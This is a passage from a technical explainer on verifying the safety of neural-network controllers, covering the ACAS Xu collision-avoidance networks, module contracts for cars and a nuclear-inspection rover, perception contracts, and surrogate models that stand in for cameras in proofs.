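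Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined this closed-loop property under conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every order exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found encounters that ended in near mid-air collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

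### Working backwards from a near collision

Every second, the system orders a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or no turn. Following every possible encounter forwards from its start would take a very large search, and most encounters would end harmlessly, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions.

They also rounded the inputs before running the networks. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. All situations that round to the same values get the same advice, so one run of a network covers them all, without calculating bounds on its output for a range of inputs. To cover every near collision, they needed 4 blocks of positions, 11 speed bands for the system's own aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 possible last orders and 2 cases for height (level throughout, or closing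 vertically). Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 groups of near collisions.

For each group, the search repeats three steps:

1. It takes the last order the aircraft followed, say a strong left turn, and undoes one second of flight. The model's equations of motion are simple enough to do this exactly.
2. It runs the networks on every rounded situation the aircraft could have been in a second earlier, and discards those in which they would not have ordered a strong left turn.
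3. It goes back another second from the situations that remain.

If none remain, no encounter can lead to that group. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. The rounding could have caused these near collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and exact inputs, and the near collisions happened again.

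In one of them, a faster intruder approached from behind. The system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks ordered a turn that took it back across that path. Developers often judge such systems by simulating many encounters with and without the system and comparing the number of near collisions. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

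Another encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle's value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction had hardly changed, but the network's input had moved from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this a strong candidate for the cause. A proof that a network tolerates small changes in its inputs would not cover such a jump.

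Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for a fast aircraft. They succeeded for aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using finer rounding and checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the proof would not help most drones. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks again allowed a near collision.

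The proof covers the system with rounded inputs. The original networks can give different advice for inputs between the rounded values, although engineers could avoid this by installing the rounding step on the aircraft. The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks.

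Random simulation finds some of the same faults, but slowly. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of the two height cases, under the same ideal assumptions. A batch produced an average of 17.07 near collisions when the aircraft were level with each other and 0.07 when they were closing vertically. Simulation also missed the more extreme cases. With the aircraft level, it never found a near collision with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. An earlier evaluation with sensor noise had put the risk of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, but it could not show whether the noise or the system was the cause. The replayed encounters show that the system alone can cause a near collision.

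Researchers trained these networks on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the result does not show that the current system has the same faults. HCAS and VCAS are two related sets of networks for horizontal and vertical advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise describes them as proof-of-concept versions inspired by early prototypes.

Checking a network alone can establish closed-loop safety if someone has first worked out which checks are sufficient. Jeannin and colleagues had proved that no near collision happens as long as each piece of vertical advice passes their test for safe regions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses that theorem, checking whether the advice of VCAS networks always passes the test. If it does, the aircraft are safe in encounters of any length, and the verifier never has to analyse the network and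 the aircraft's motion together. This requirement follows from a proof about the whole encounter, whereas the ten ACAS Xu rules describe sensible advice in particular situations.

### Contracts between modules

Contracts apply the same idea to a system with several modules. Engineers check that each assumption in a module's contract follows from another module's guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls combining these local guarantees the central challenge once engineers have found parts small enough to verify.

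Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and three modules have these contracts:

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight and clear weather | The measured distance is within 2 metres of the true distance |
| Brakes | Dry road and sound brake pads | The car starts to slow within 0.1 seconds of an order, at 6 metres per second squared or more |
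| Control | Speed of at most 20 metres per second, and the guarantees of perception and brakes | The car stops before it reaches the obstacle |

The control module orders full braking when the measured distance falls to 37⅓ metres. The true distance is then at least 35⅓ metres. The car covers 2 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves at least 33⅓ metres. It needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33⅓ metres to stop, so in the worst case it stops exactly at the obstacle.

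If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car reaches the obstacle in the worst case at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 33⅓), or about 11.5 metres per second (42 km/h). Even with perfect perception, it would hit at 10.8 metres per second. If the road is dry but the distance error reaches 6 metres, the car has only 29⅓ metres left when it starts to brake and hits at about 6.9 metres per second. In both cases the proofs are still valid, but one of their assumptions is false.

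The contracts also set no limit on how old a distance measurement can be. If perception delivers ten measurements a second, the car can pass the 37⅓-metre mark and travel another 2 metres before the control module receives a measurement that shows it. It can then hit the obstacle at up to 4.9 metres per second, even on a dry road with distances accurate to 2 metres. The control engineers assumed that the measured distance was always up to date, but nobody wrote this down, so nobody checked whether perception guaranteed it.

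Joining contracts removes an assumption only if another module guarantees it. The control module assumes accurate distances, which the perception module guarantees, but no module can guarantee a dry road. Every assumption about the outside world therefore remains in the claim about the whole car, which is that it stops in time on a dry road, in daylight and clear weather, with sound brake pads and at no more than 20 metres per second.

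### A rover in a nuclear store

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to a complete robot, a wheeled rover that inspects 12 points in a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Luckcuck and colleagues designed the ROS Contract Language, in which engineers write each node's inputs, outputs, assumptions and guarantees as logical formulas.

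Their simplest rule joins two nodes in a row. If A₁ and G₁ are the first node's assumption and guarantee, A₂ and G₂ are the second's, and ◇ again means "eventually", the rule is:

- A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁, and A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂;
- the first node's output is the second node's input;
- G₁ ⇒ A₂;
- therefore A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂.

Other rules cover nodes whose outputs branch or merge. Engineers apply the rules by hand and can verify each node with whatever method suits it.

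| Node | Guarantee | How Luckcuck and colleagues checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It outputs exactly one estimated position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | It reports arrival when the rover's estimated position matches the point it was told to reach | 47 simulated trips |
| Agent | It inspects each point and moves on, or heads for the exit if radiation is dangerous or no points remain | Model checking |
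| Radiation sensor | It marks the point as inspected and classes the reading as green, orange or red | Proof by hand about a short model program |

They derived a property of the system from these contracts: if the rover has a unique estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold.

This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The guarantees fit together easily because the assumptions are minimal. The agent assumes only that the radiation status is one of three colours, and the sensor has no other output. Localisation guarantees a single position but not an accurate one. If it places the rover in the wrong aisle, every contract can still hold while the rover records inspections of points it never visited. The rules also contain no deadlines, so checking them would not reveal a timing mismatch like the one in the braking example.

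The checks on the nodes also differ in strength. On the simulated trips, the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its target on average and 43 centimetres away on the worst trip. Luckcuck and colleagues had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that navigation met its contract, although the worst trip exceeded that tolerance.

Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that no formal link connects the contracts to the checks. This matters for the agent's contract, which requires the agent to inspect any point it has reached and not yet inspected, and also to leave whenever radiation is orange or red. If radiation is orange at an uninspected point, the agent cannot do both. The property they gave the model checker avoids the conflict by requiring an inspection only when the agent believes there is no danger. That reading is sensible, but a person supplied it, and no tool compared it with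 the contract.

They found another mismatch themselves. The agent's "inspect" command does not name a point, so an agent that skipped point 4 could still satisfy the requirement to inspect eventually by inspecting point 5. They added a second property that covers which points the agent believes it has inspected.

When engineers derive a system property from the parts, it may be weaker than the one they need, as happened with a second rover. An earlier project had started from the requirement that this rover never runs out of battery, and had checked that its modules' contracts implied it. When Luckcuck and colleagues combined the contracts using their own rules, they could show only that the rover recharges fully when required. A rover that does so could still run out of battery on the way to the charger. The researchers value their approach because it can reveal system properties that nobody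 specified in advance, but it does not ensure that these include the property engineers need.

Contracts make a system easier to change. Luckcuck and colleagues replaced the agent with a version written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and only had to check the new agent against the old contract. They also reviewed 56 published verification attempts and judged that their approach would suit the systems in 20 of them. Most of the unsuitable systems were distributed, such as swarms with an unspecified number of robots, and four were monolithic.

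### How accurate does perception have to be?

In the braking example, the 2-metre limit on perception error was given. Engineers can instead work out such a limit from what the rest of the system needs, and they call the result a perception contract.

*Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) treats the camera and the network as one module, so it doesn't need a formula for what each image shows. The module turns the car's true position into an estimated position. Engineers can compare the two in a simulator or on a test track, where they know the true position.

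A perception contract lists the acceptable estimates for each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) set out two conditions for such a contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Both refer to an invariant set of safe states, as do the proofs about control laws.

- **Correctness:** from any state in the set, the controller keeps the system in the set if it receives any acceptable estimate.
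- **Conformance:** from any state in the set, and in the specified surroundings, the real perception module produces an acceptable estimate.

The acceptable error can vary with the situation. A distance estimate that is 20 metres too long does no harm when the obstacle is 100 metres away, because the car will take many more measurements before it has to brake.

The invariant also solves a problem that arises in any closed loop. Suppose a car stays in its lane as long as its estimates are good, and its estimates are good as long as it stays in its lane, because all the training images were taken there. Each contract depends on the other, so neither can be established first. Luckcuck and colleagues assume that no contracts depend on each other this way. With an invariant, the argument moves forward in time. The car starts in its lane, so its first estimate is good, so it is still in its lane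 a moment later, and so on.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and a model of the car's motion. They have to test conformance because it depends on the camera, the network and the weather. Hsieh does this by sampling simulations and estimating how often the real module breaks the contract. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly sets a statistical limit on the perception error, then uses reachability analysis on the whole loop over a fixed period. In both cases, the proof relies on a premise that has been tested but not proved. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the approach to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the needle 5 below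 the limit will not speed, but the driver has to know that the error is never larger than that.

Working out a contract can show where a system should not operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studied an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its method identified the conditions in which each would be safe and others, such as a low sun, that might make it unsafe.

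Miao and colleagues tested what happens when conformance fails. In a driving simulator, a car had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the simulator supplied the true distances and angles, the car was safe in all 54. When two trained networks estimated them instead, the car left its lane or hit the other car in 45. The nine safe scenarios were those with clear skies, and the researchers had deliberately chosen severe rain, fog and darkness for the others.

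Miao and colleagues then added a correction step. It works out which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. They proved that this keeps the car safe if the set of possible states always contains the true one. The step made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the trips by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, according to the logs, the set had sometimes missed the true state, so the theorem, though correct, did not apply.

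On data from scenarios outside the training data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. This is not the safety rate for a trip, because a trip involves many estimates. If misses were independent, the chance of having none in 50 estimates would be only 1%. In practice, a single miss may do no harm, but a series of misses in the same fog bank may cause a crash.

### Joining proofs and tests into one number

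In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) developed a tool that combines proved, tested and assumed contracts into a single probability. They tried it on a simplified emergency-braking system that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front.

The system measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee two of these sensors to within 0.1 metres: the radar if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, and the middle reading cannot lie outside the range of those two. The researchers proved this in the proof assistant Lean. The proof covered 35% of the simulated scenarios, so they could spend all eight hours of their simulation budget on the other 65%.

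The tool then put the claim together:

| Contract | Probability that it holds | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured distance is accurate | At least 95.59% | 99.9% | Proof, sensor guarantees and simulation |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount | At least 99% | 99.9% | Assumed, as a stand-in for separate tests |
| The controller brakes when the measured distance is too short | Certain | | Proof |
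| **The car keeps its distance** | **At least 94.59%** | **99.8%** | All of the above |

The tool combines the probabilities by assuming the worst case, in which perception and brakes never fail in the same scenario. The chances of failure, 4.41% and 1%, then add up to 5.41%. The two confidences multiply to 99.8%, so if the researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, the lower limit it produced would be correct at least 99.8% of the time.

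Without the sensor guarantees, the same eight hours of simulation gave a limit of 91.55%, a figure the tool passed within 15 minutes when it used them. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the limit rose from 99.61% to 99.81% at 99.9% confidence.

In the drone example, the improvement comes from counting some scenarios as passes without running them. The drone never failed in either analysis, so the limit depends only on the number of scenarios it passed. Simulation alone supplied 1,752 passes. The combined analysis had 3,718, but the researchers had simulated only 1,738 of them. The tool counted the other 1,980 as passes because they fell within the sensors' and the drone's rated conditions, where the proof applied.

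The gain is therefore only as reliable as the guarantees behind the proof. In the braking study, the tool treated the sensor guarantees as certain. If they failed in 5% of the scenarios that the proof covers, the final figure could be too high by 1.75 percentage points, more than half of the improvement. The figure also describes simulated driving with simple sensor models, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Even if the figure is accurate, the car could still come too close in about one scenario in 18. The study demonstrates how to calculate such a figure, without making a case for putting this system on the road.

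With this method, developers who retrain a network have to repeat only the tests that involve it. The proofs are also getting faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing those for the car by hand, but the AI programming tool Claude Code wrote the ones for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contracts, so an AI system cannot make its task easier by proving a weaker statement.

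### How much confidence does a chain deserve?

The failure rates of contracts in a chain can add up. If ten contracts each hold in at least 99% of scenarios, all ten hold together in at least 90%. To support a claim of 99.99% for the whole system, each contract would have to hold in about 99.999% of scenarios, and eight hours of simulation is far too little to show that.

Proving one part of a system correct does not make up for weak evidence about another. The check on the rover's agent covered every run of its program, but the claim that the rover inspects the right places can be no stronger than the evidence from the 47 navigation trips and the code review of localisation. Neither came with a probability, so nobody can calculate one for the whole rover.

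Links can also fail together. This does not invalidate the calculation for a chain in which every link has to work, because ScenicProver's rule already allows for the worst case, but it matters when one part backs up another. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 100 encounters, both will miss it once in 10,000 only if their failures are unrelated, and may both miss it as often as once in 100 if heavy snow causes both to fail.

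Shared causes can make accidents worse too. In the braking example, rain could reduce the braking to 4 metres per second squared and raise the distance error to 6 metres. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 12.9 metres per second, faster than with either fault alone. Engineers who treated the faults as unrelated would expect this combination to be very rare, but it could happen whenever it rained.

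The evidence for different links can also be related. Vin and colleagues assume that all their evidence is independent, so they can multiply confidences. This assumption barely affects the arithmetic. Two confidences of 99.9% multiply to 99.8001%, and the worst possible dependence would lower this only to 99.8%.

But those percentages account only for the chance that the sampled scenarios don't represent the simulator's own world. Suppose engineers test perception and brakes in the same simulator, which makes wet roads too grippy and rain too easy to see through. Both results are then too optimistic, and more simulation will raise the stated confidence without correcting either. Using two simulators would help only if their developers used different data about rain.

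Engineers can look for such connections by comparing assumptions across contracts. In the braking example, perception's assumption of "clear weather" and the brakes' assumption of a "dry road" will usually be false at the same time. But comparing contracts cannot reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as how often perception delivers a measurement. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, told Quanta Magazine that most errors come from things people think they know.

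## What can be proved when a camera or a learned part is replaced by an approximation?

Bak and Tran could trace encounters through the ACAS Xu networks because those networks receive distances, angles and speeds, which the equations of motion supply. In a car that brakes by camera, the network receives pixels instead. To carry a proof through one step of the car's control loop, a verifier starts with a set of states, such as all distances between 30 and 31 metres at speeds between 10 and 11 metres per second. The verifier then needs every image the camera could deliver from those states, every braking command the network could give in response, and every state those commands could lead to. Existing tools can work out the commands and the next states, but nobody can write down the set of images, because it also depends on the light, the weather and the appearance of whatever is ahead.

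Engineers can verify the system with a surrogate, a simpler model that replaces the camera or the whole perception module. The surrogate may be a trained network that generates images, a geometric model of the lens and the scene, or a table of the perception module's error rates.

### A network that draws what the camera would see

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway with a camera on its wing. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

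The researchers used 10,000 images from a flight simulator to train a second network, the generator, to produce the image for a given position and heading. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator trains against another network that is trained to distinguish its images from the originals. The same position and heading can correspond to several images, for example with or without a dash of the centreline in view, so the generator has two extra inputs, called latent variables, that produce this variation.

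Feeding the generator's images straight into the controller makes one larger network whose four inputs are position, heading and the two latent variables. A verifier can bound the network's output over ranges of these inputs. Without the generator, it would have to search 128 pixel values, and most combinations of those look nothing like a runway. The images have so few pixels because the researchers shrank them to 8 by 16, in grey. They also trained a smaller network to imitate the original generator, because verifiers could not handle the original.

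Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle and listed the cells the aircraft could enter next. For starting positions within 10 metres of the centreline and heading errors of at most 10 degrees, the set of possible states shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there.

This result covers every image the generator can produce within the latent range. The researchers first let each latent variable run from −1 to 1, but narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8 because the extremes often produced visibly flawed images. To check what the generator might be missing, they searched for the generated image closest to each training image. In the worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway,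 so the check could not show how well the generator would work elsewhere.

### Ten thousand cells for a braking car

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies the idea to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Twenty times a second, one network uses a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels to estimate the distance to the vehicle, and another chooses the braking force. The benchmark covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, whatever images the generator produces.

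A step-by-step analysis verified none of the cells, not even the one in which the car is almost 60 metres away and moving at less than 0.3 metres per second. The cause was rounding, which here happens only in the analysis, unlike Bak and Tran's rounding of inputs. In a twentieth of a second such a car covers at most 1.5 centimetres, but if it starts at the near edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one. The verifier then treats every position in that cell as possible, including the near edge, and still allows a speed of 0.3 metres per second. After 100 steps, the set of possible states includes a collision, although a real car could have moved at most 1.5 metres.

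Cai and colleagues reduced the error by joining several steps into one network and rounding only at the end. The network contains a copy of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion for each step. They verified 384 cells with two steps and 2,669 with three. Simulation found collisions in another 3,463, which left 3,868 unresolved. Networks with more steps took too long to analyse.

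Slowing the controller to ten decisions a second cut the share of unresolved cells from 38.7% to 7.4%, because the car moved further between roundings. This made the car easier to verify even though simulated collisions became slightly more common, so the unresolved cells were due more to the method than to the car.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verified or falsified every cell of the grey version with the same generator. They first simulated 5,000 random starts in each cell and marked the cell as falsified if any ended in a collision. For the rest, they worked forwards to compute the states the car could reach, and split cells that remained unresolved into smaller pieces. Where this was not enough, they also worked backwards from a collision and showed that the car could not reach any of the states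 leading to it. The backward step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 verified cells.

| Version | Researchers | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 20 decisions a second | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, 20 decisions a second | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, 10 decisions a second | Cai and colleagues | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
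| Colour, 20 decisions a second, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

At full braking, the modelled car slows at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. By this arithmetic, more than nine in ten of the 3,464 falsified cells contain a start from which no controller could stop in time, so these cells don't mean that the controller is bad. A falsified cell may also contain safe starts.

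The colour version is harder. Cai and colleagues' colour generator has 3.86 million parameters, and the resulting problem did not fit in the memory of a large graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues trained a generator with only 29,000 parameters and resolved over 80% of the cells. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and they estimate that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 hours.

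They also had to replace the perception network. The original uses attention, the operation that makes transformers hard to verify. It lets each part of an image influence how the network processes every other part. In about ten hours of computing, the procedure verified this many cells with three different perception networks:

| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells verified |
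|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

Networks with attention had roughly half as many verified cells as networks of equal size and accuracy without it. The largest network was more than twice as accurate as the others but by far the hardest to verify. An engineer who chooses the easiest network to verify may therefore get a car that judges distance less well.

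### What the latent variables mean

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning. In the grey benchmark, each of the four lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can translate that range into weather or light. An engineer therefore can't use the complete result for the grey version to work out in which conditions the car is safe.

Akinwande and colleagues gave their colour generator a latent variable with a clear meaning, the height of the sun, which ranges from the horizon to directly overhead. They call the generator a world model, a narrower use of the term than Dalrymple and colleagues', since it only draws what the camera would see. The verifier lets the sun's height change freely from one image to the next. The proof therefore covers every constant sun height, but it must also cover a sun that jumps from the horizon to its highest point in a twentieth of a second, which makes the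 proof harder than necessary. It does not cover rain, fog or dirt on the lens.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables from the image generator. The generator then draws exactly one image for each state, so the verifier has fewer images to account for. The researchers covered small patches of each image, measured how much the controller's command changed, and trained the generator to be most accurate where the change was largest. On four simulated tasks, the bounds on the safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times tighter than with a GAN. Because each state has only one image, the proof doesn't cover variation in lighting or anything else outside the modelled state.

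The new colour generator's images resemble the simulator's more closely than the GAN's do. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the new generator scored 0.823 and the GAN 0.489. The comparison slightly favoured the new generator, which had trained on images recorded in the same way as the test images. The GAN used in the completed grey benchmark scored 0.449. It reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost much of its structure, so the most complete proof concerns images that are among the least faithful.

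Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the surrogate only on simulated images. They also don't claim that their bounds account for rounding errors in the verification software, the kind of error that Szász and colleagues exploited.

### Deriving the images from geometry

For some objects, engineers can calculate the image instead of training a network to generate it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. Its model projects each corner of the object through an ideal lens and fills in the pixels between the corners. The model has the form of a neural network, but its parameters come from the camera's focal length and the object's dimensions.

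One trained network estimates a camera's position and angle relative to a sign, with a proved limit on the error. The limit applies only if the whole sign is visible and the real black-and-white image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set number of pixels. If a sign looks the same from two quite different angles, engineers must exclude those angles. In a test with a real camera that records changes in brightness, the errors stayed within the limit.

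If these conditions hold, the model and its pixel allowance together over-approximate the camera. They include every image the camera can deliver, so the error limit applies to the real camera too. Whole scenes are much harder. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds the scene from triangles and groups the camera positions that produce identical images. It took about an hour for artificial roads with up to 800 triangle edges. A pedestrian in a winter coat is harder to model this way because the shape has no fixed list of corners.

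### Replacing perception by its error rates

Another approach avoids images altogether. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed an experimental Boeing system that also keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. They ran its perception network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one range of headings with another:

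| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

They made a similar table for the aircraft's position and used the percentages as probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state. At each step, the chain draws an estimate at random according to the tables, the controller reacts to it, and the aircraft moves.

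Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. Multiplying the probabilities in the two tables gives a 27% chance that an error makes the controller turn right. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and heading further right. From there, the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, mostly because the network classifies the aircraft as on the centreline and heading left. In this coarse model, a second right turn takes the heading past the 35-degree safety limit. The chance of both errors in a row is about 1%. The same failure to the left is extremely unlikely, because the network never classified a left heading as a right one.

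A probabilistic model checker does this calculation for every possible path. For 30 steps, it took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the perception network doesn't affect the time, because the chain contains only the network's error rates.

The rates are estimates, so the error with a rate of zero in the table may still be possible. If the 2,101 images of left headings were independent samples, its true rate could be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but the calculation didn't finish within two hours when it covered more than four steps, and it left out errors that had never occurred in the data.

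In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build the uncertainty into the chain by dividing the distance to an obstacle into bands and giving each band a range of detection rates. For example, if a network detects the obstacle in 95 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 89% to 98%. They then widen the range further, because detection at the far end of a band can be worse than the band's average. The model checker assumes the worst rates within these ranges.

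They tested this on a simulated braking system whose true detection rates they knew. The true probability of stopping safely always lay within the computed range. Without the extra widening, it lay within the range only when the bands were very narrow. Their theorem assumes the widening is large enough, and in practice whether it is depends on a curve fitted to the data.

### When one missed frame leads to another

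A table of error rates doesn't show whether errors come singly or in runs. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability that it misses five given frames in a row is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, perhaps because low sun hides the pedestrian for a second or so. The first of the five frames is still a miss with probability 0.01, but all five are misses with probability

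0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066.

Five misses in a row then happen in about one encounter in 150, instead of one in ten billion. Both cameras still miss 1% of images overall, as long as a new run of misses starts after about one detection in a thousand, so a test on shuffled single images would give the same result for both. If the car that sees a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and takes ten images a second misses five times in a row, it stops about 2 metres away instead of 7, which breaks the ten-foot requirement.

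Driving software usually tracks objects from frame to frame, so it can bridge short gaps in detection but not long ones. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a 1% miss rate, the probability of missing the car in 14 given consecutive frames is 10⁻²⁸ if misses are independent, and about 0.0025 if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9.

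*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports similar results from simulations of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the detection rate did.

Engineers can add the pattern to a Markov chain by including in its state whether the last frame was a miss. They then need continuous video to estimate how long misses last, which may vary with the weather. *The missing link* (2021) therefore proposes a separate formula for each condition, such as rain or snow, to turn error rates for single frames into a limit on dangerous sequences. Mitra and colleagues note that many of the methods they surveyed treat each image separately, and list this as a problem for future work.

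A proof that uses a generator holds however errors are spread over time, because the verifier allows any latent values at every step, including those that make every image as misleading as the generator can make it. However, the proof covers only errors caused by images the generator can produce. If glare blinds the real camera and the generator never produces glare, the proof leaves out the whole run.

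### How far is the surrogate from the real camera?

The three kinds of surrogate support different conclusions, and each leaves something for engineers to show about the real system.

| Surrogate | What a successful analysis establishes | What engineers still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sound over-approximation, such as the model of a sign | The property holds for every image the camera can deliver in the stated conditions | The scene, the lens and the image noise meet those conditions |
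| Learned generator | The property holds for every image the generator can draw | The camera's images affect the controller as the drawn ones do |
| Measured error rates | A failure has a certain probability, or at most that probability | The rates apply in service, and errors follow the assumed pattern over time |

The surrogate also affects what a failed check means. With an over-approximation, a collision may be a false alarm. A collision found by simulating with a generator does happen with the generated images, but engineers have to reproduce it with the real camera before they can attribute it to the car. A Markov chain produces a probability, which they can compare only with the results of many drives.

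Similarity scores on held-out images, which the generator did not see in training, are weak evidence about the gap between the real camera and the generator that replaces it. The scores average over pixels, but an error of a few pixels on a distant car can change the braking command even when a large error in the sky does not. Comparing the controller's outputs on the real and generated images is more useful. However, a proof needs a bound on the largest difference between those outputs, and the average difference doesn't provide one.

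*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* uses conformal prediction to find a limit on perception errors that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record 99 drives, note the largest error on each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next drive comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. That error therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th in the sorted list. Reachability analysis can then allow for any error up to that limit at every step. If it finds no collision, the next drive is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

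Each drive counts as one sample, so correlated errors within a drive are not a problem. Setting a separate limit for each moment would also work, but it would take far more data. With 100 moments, each limit would have to hold with a probability of 99.95% to give the same overall confidence, and that would take at least 1,999 drives.

A single limit for the whole drive can be too loose to prove anything, because it has to be large enough to cover the worst spot. The method therefore divides the states into regions, such as high and low speed, and gives each its own limit. The allowed chances of failure across the regions add up to the chosen 5%. Engineers could bound the gap between a generator and a camera in the same way, by recording the largest difference on each drive between the commands that real and generated images produce.

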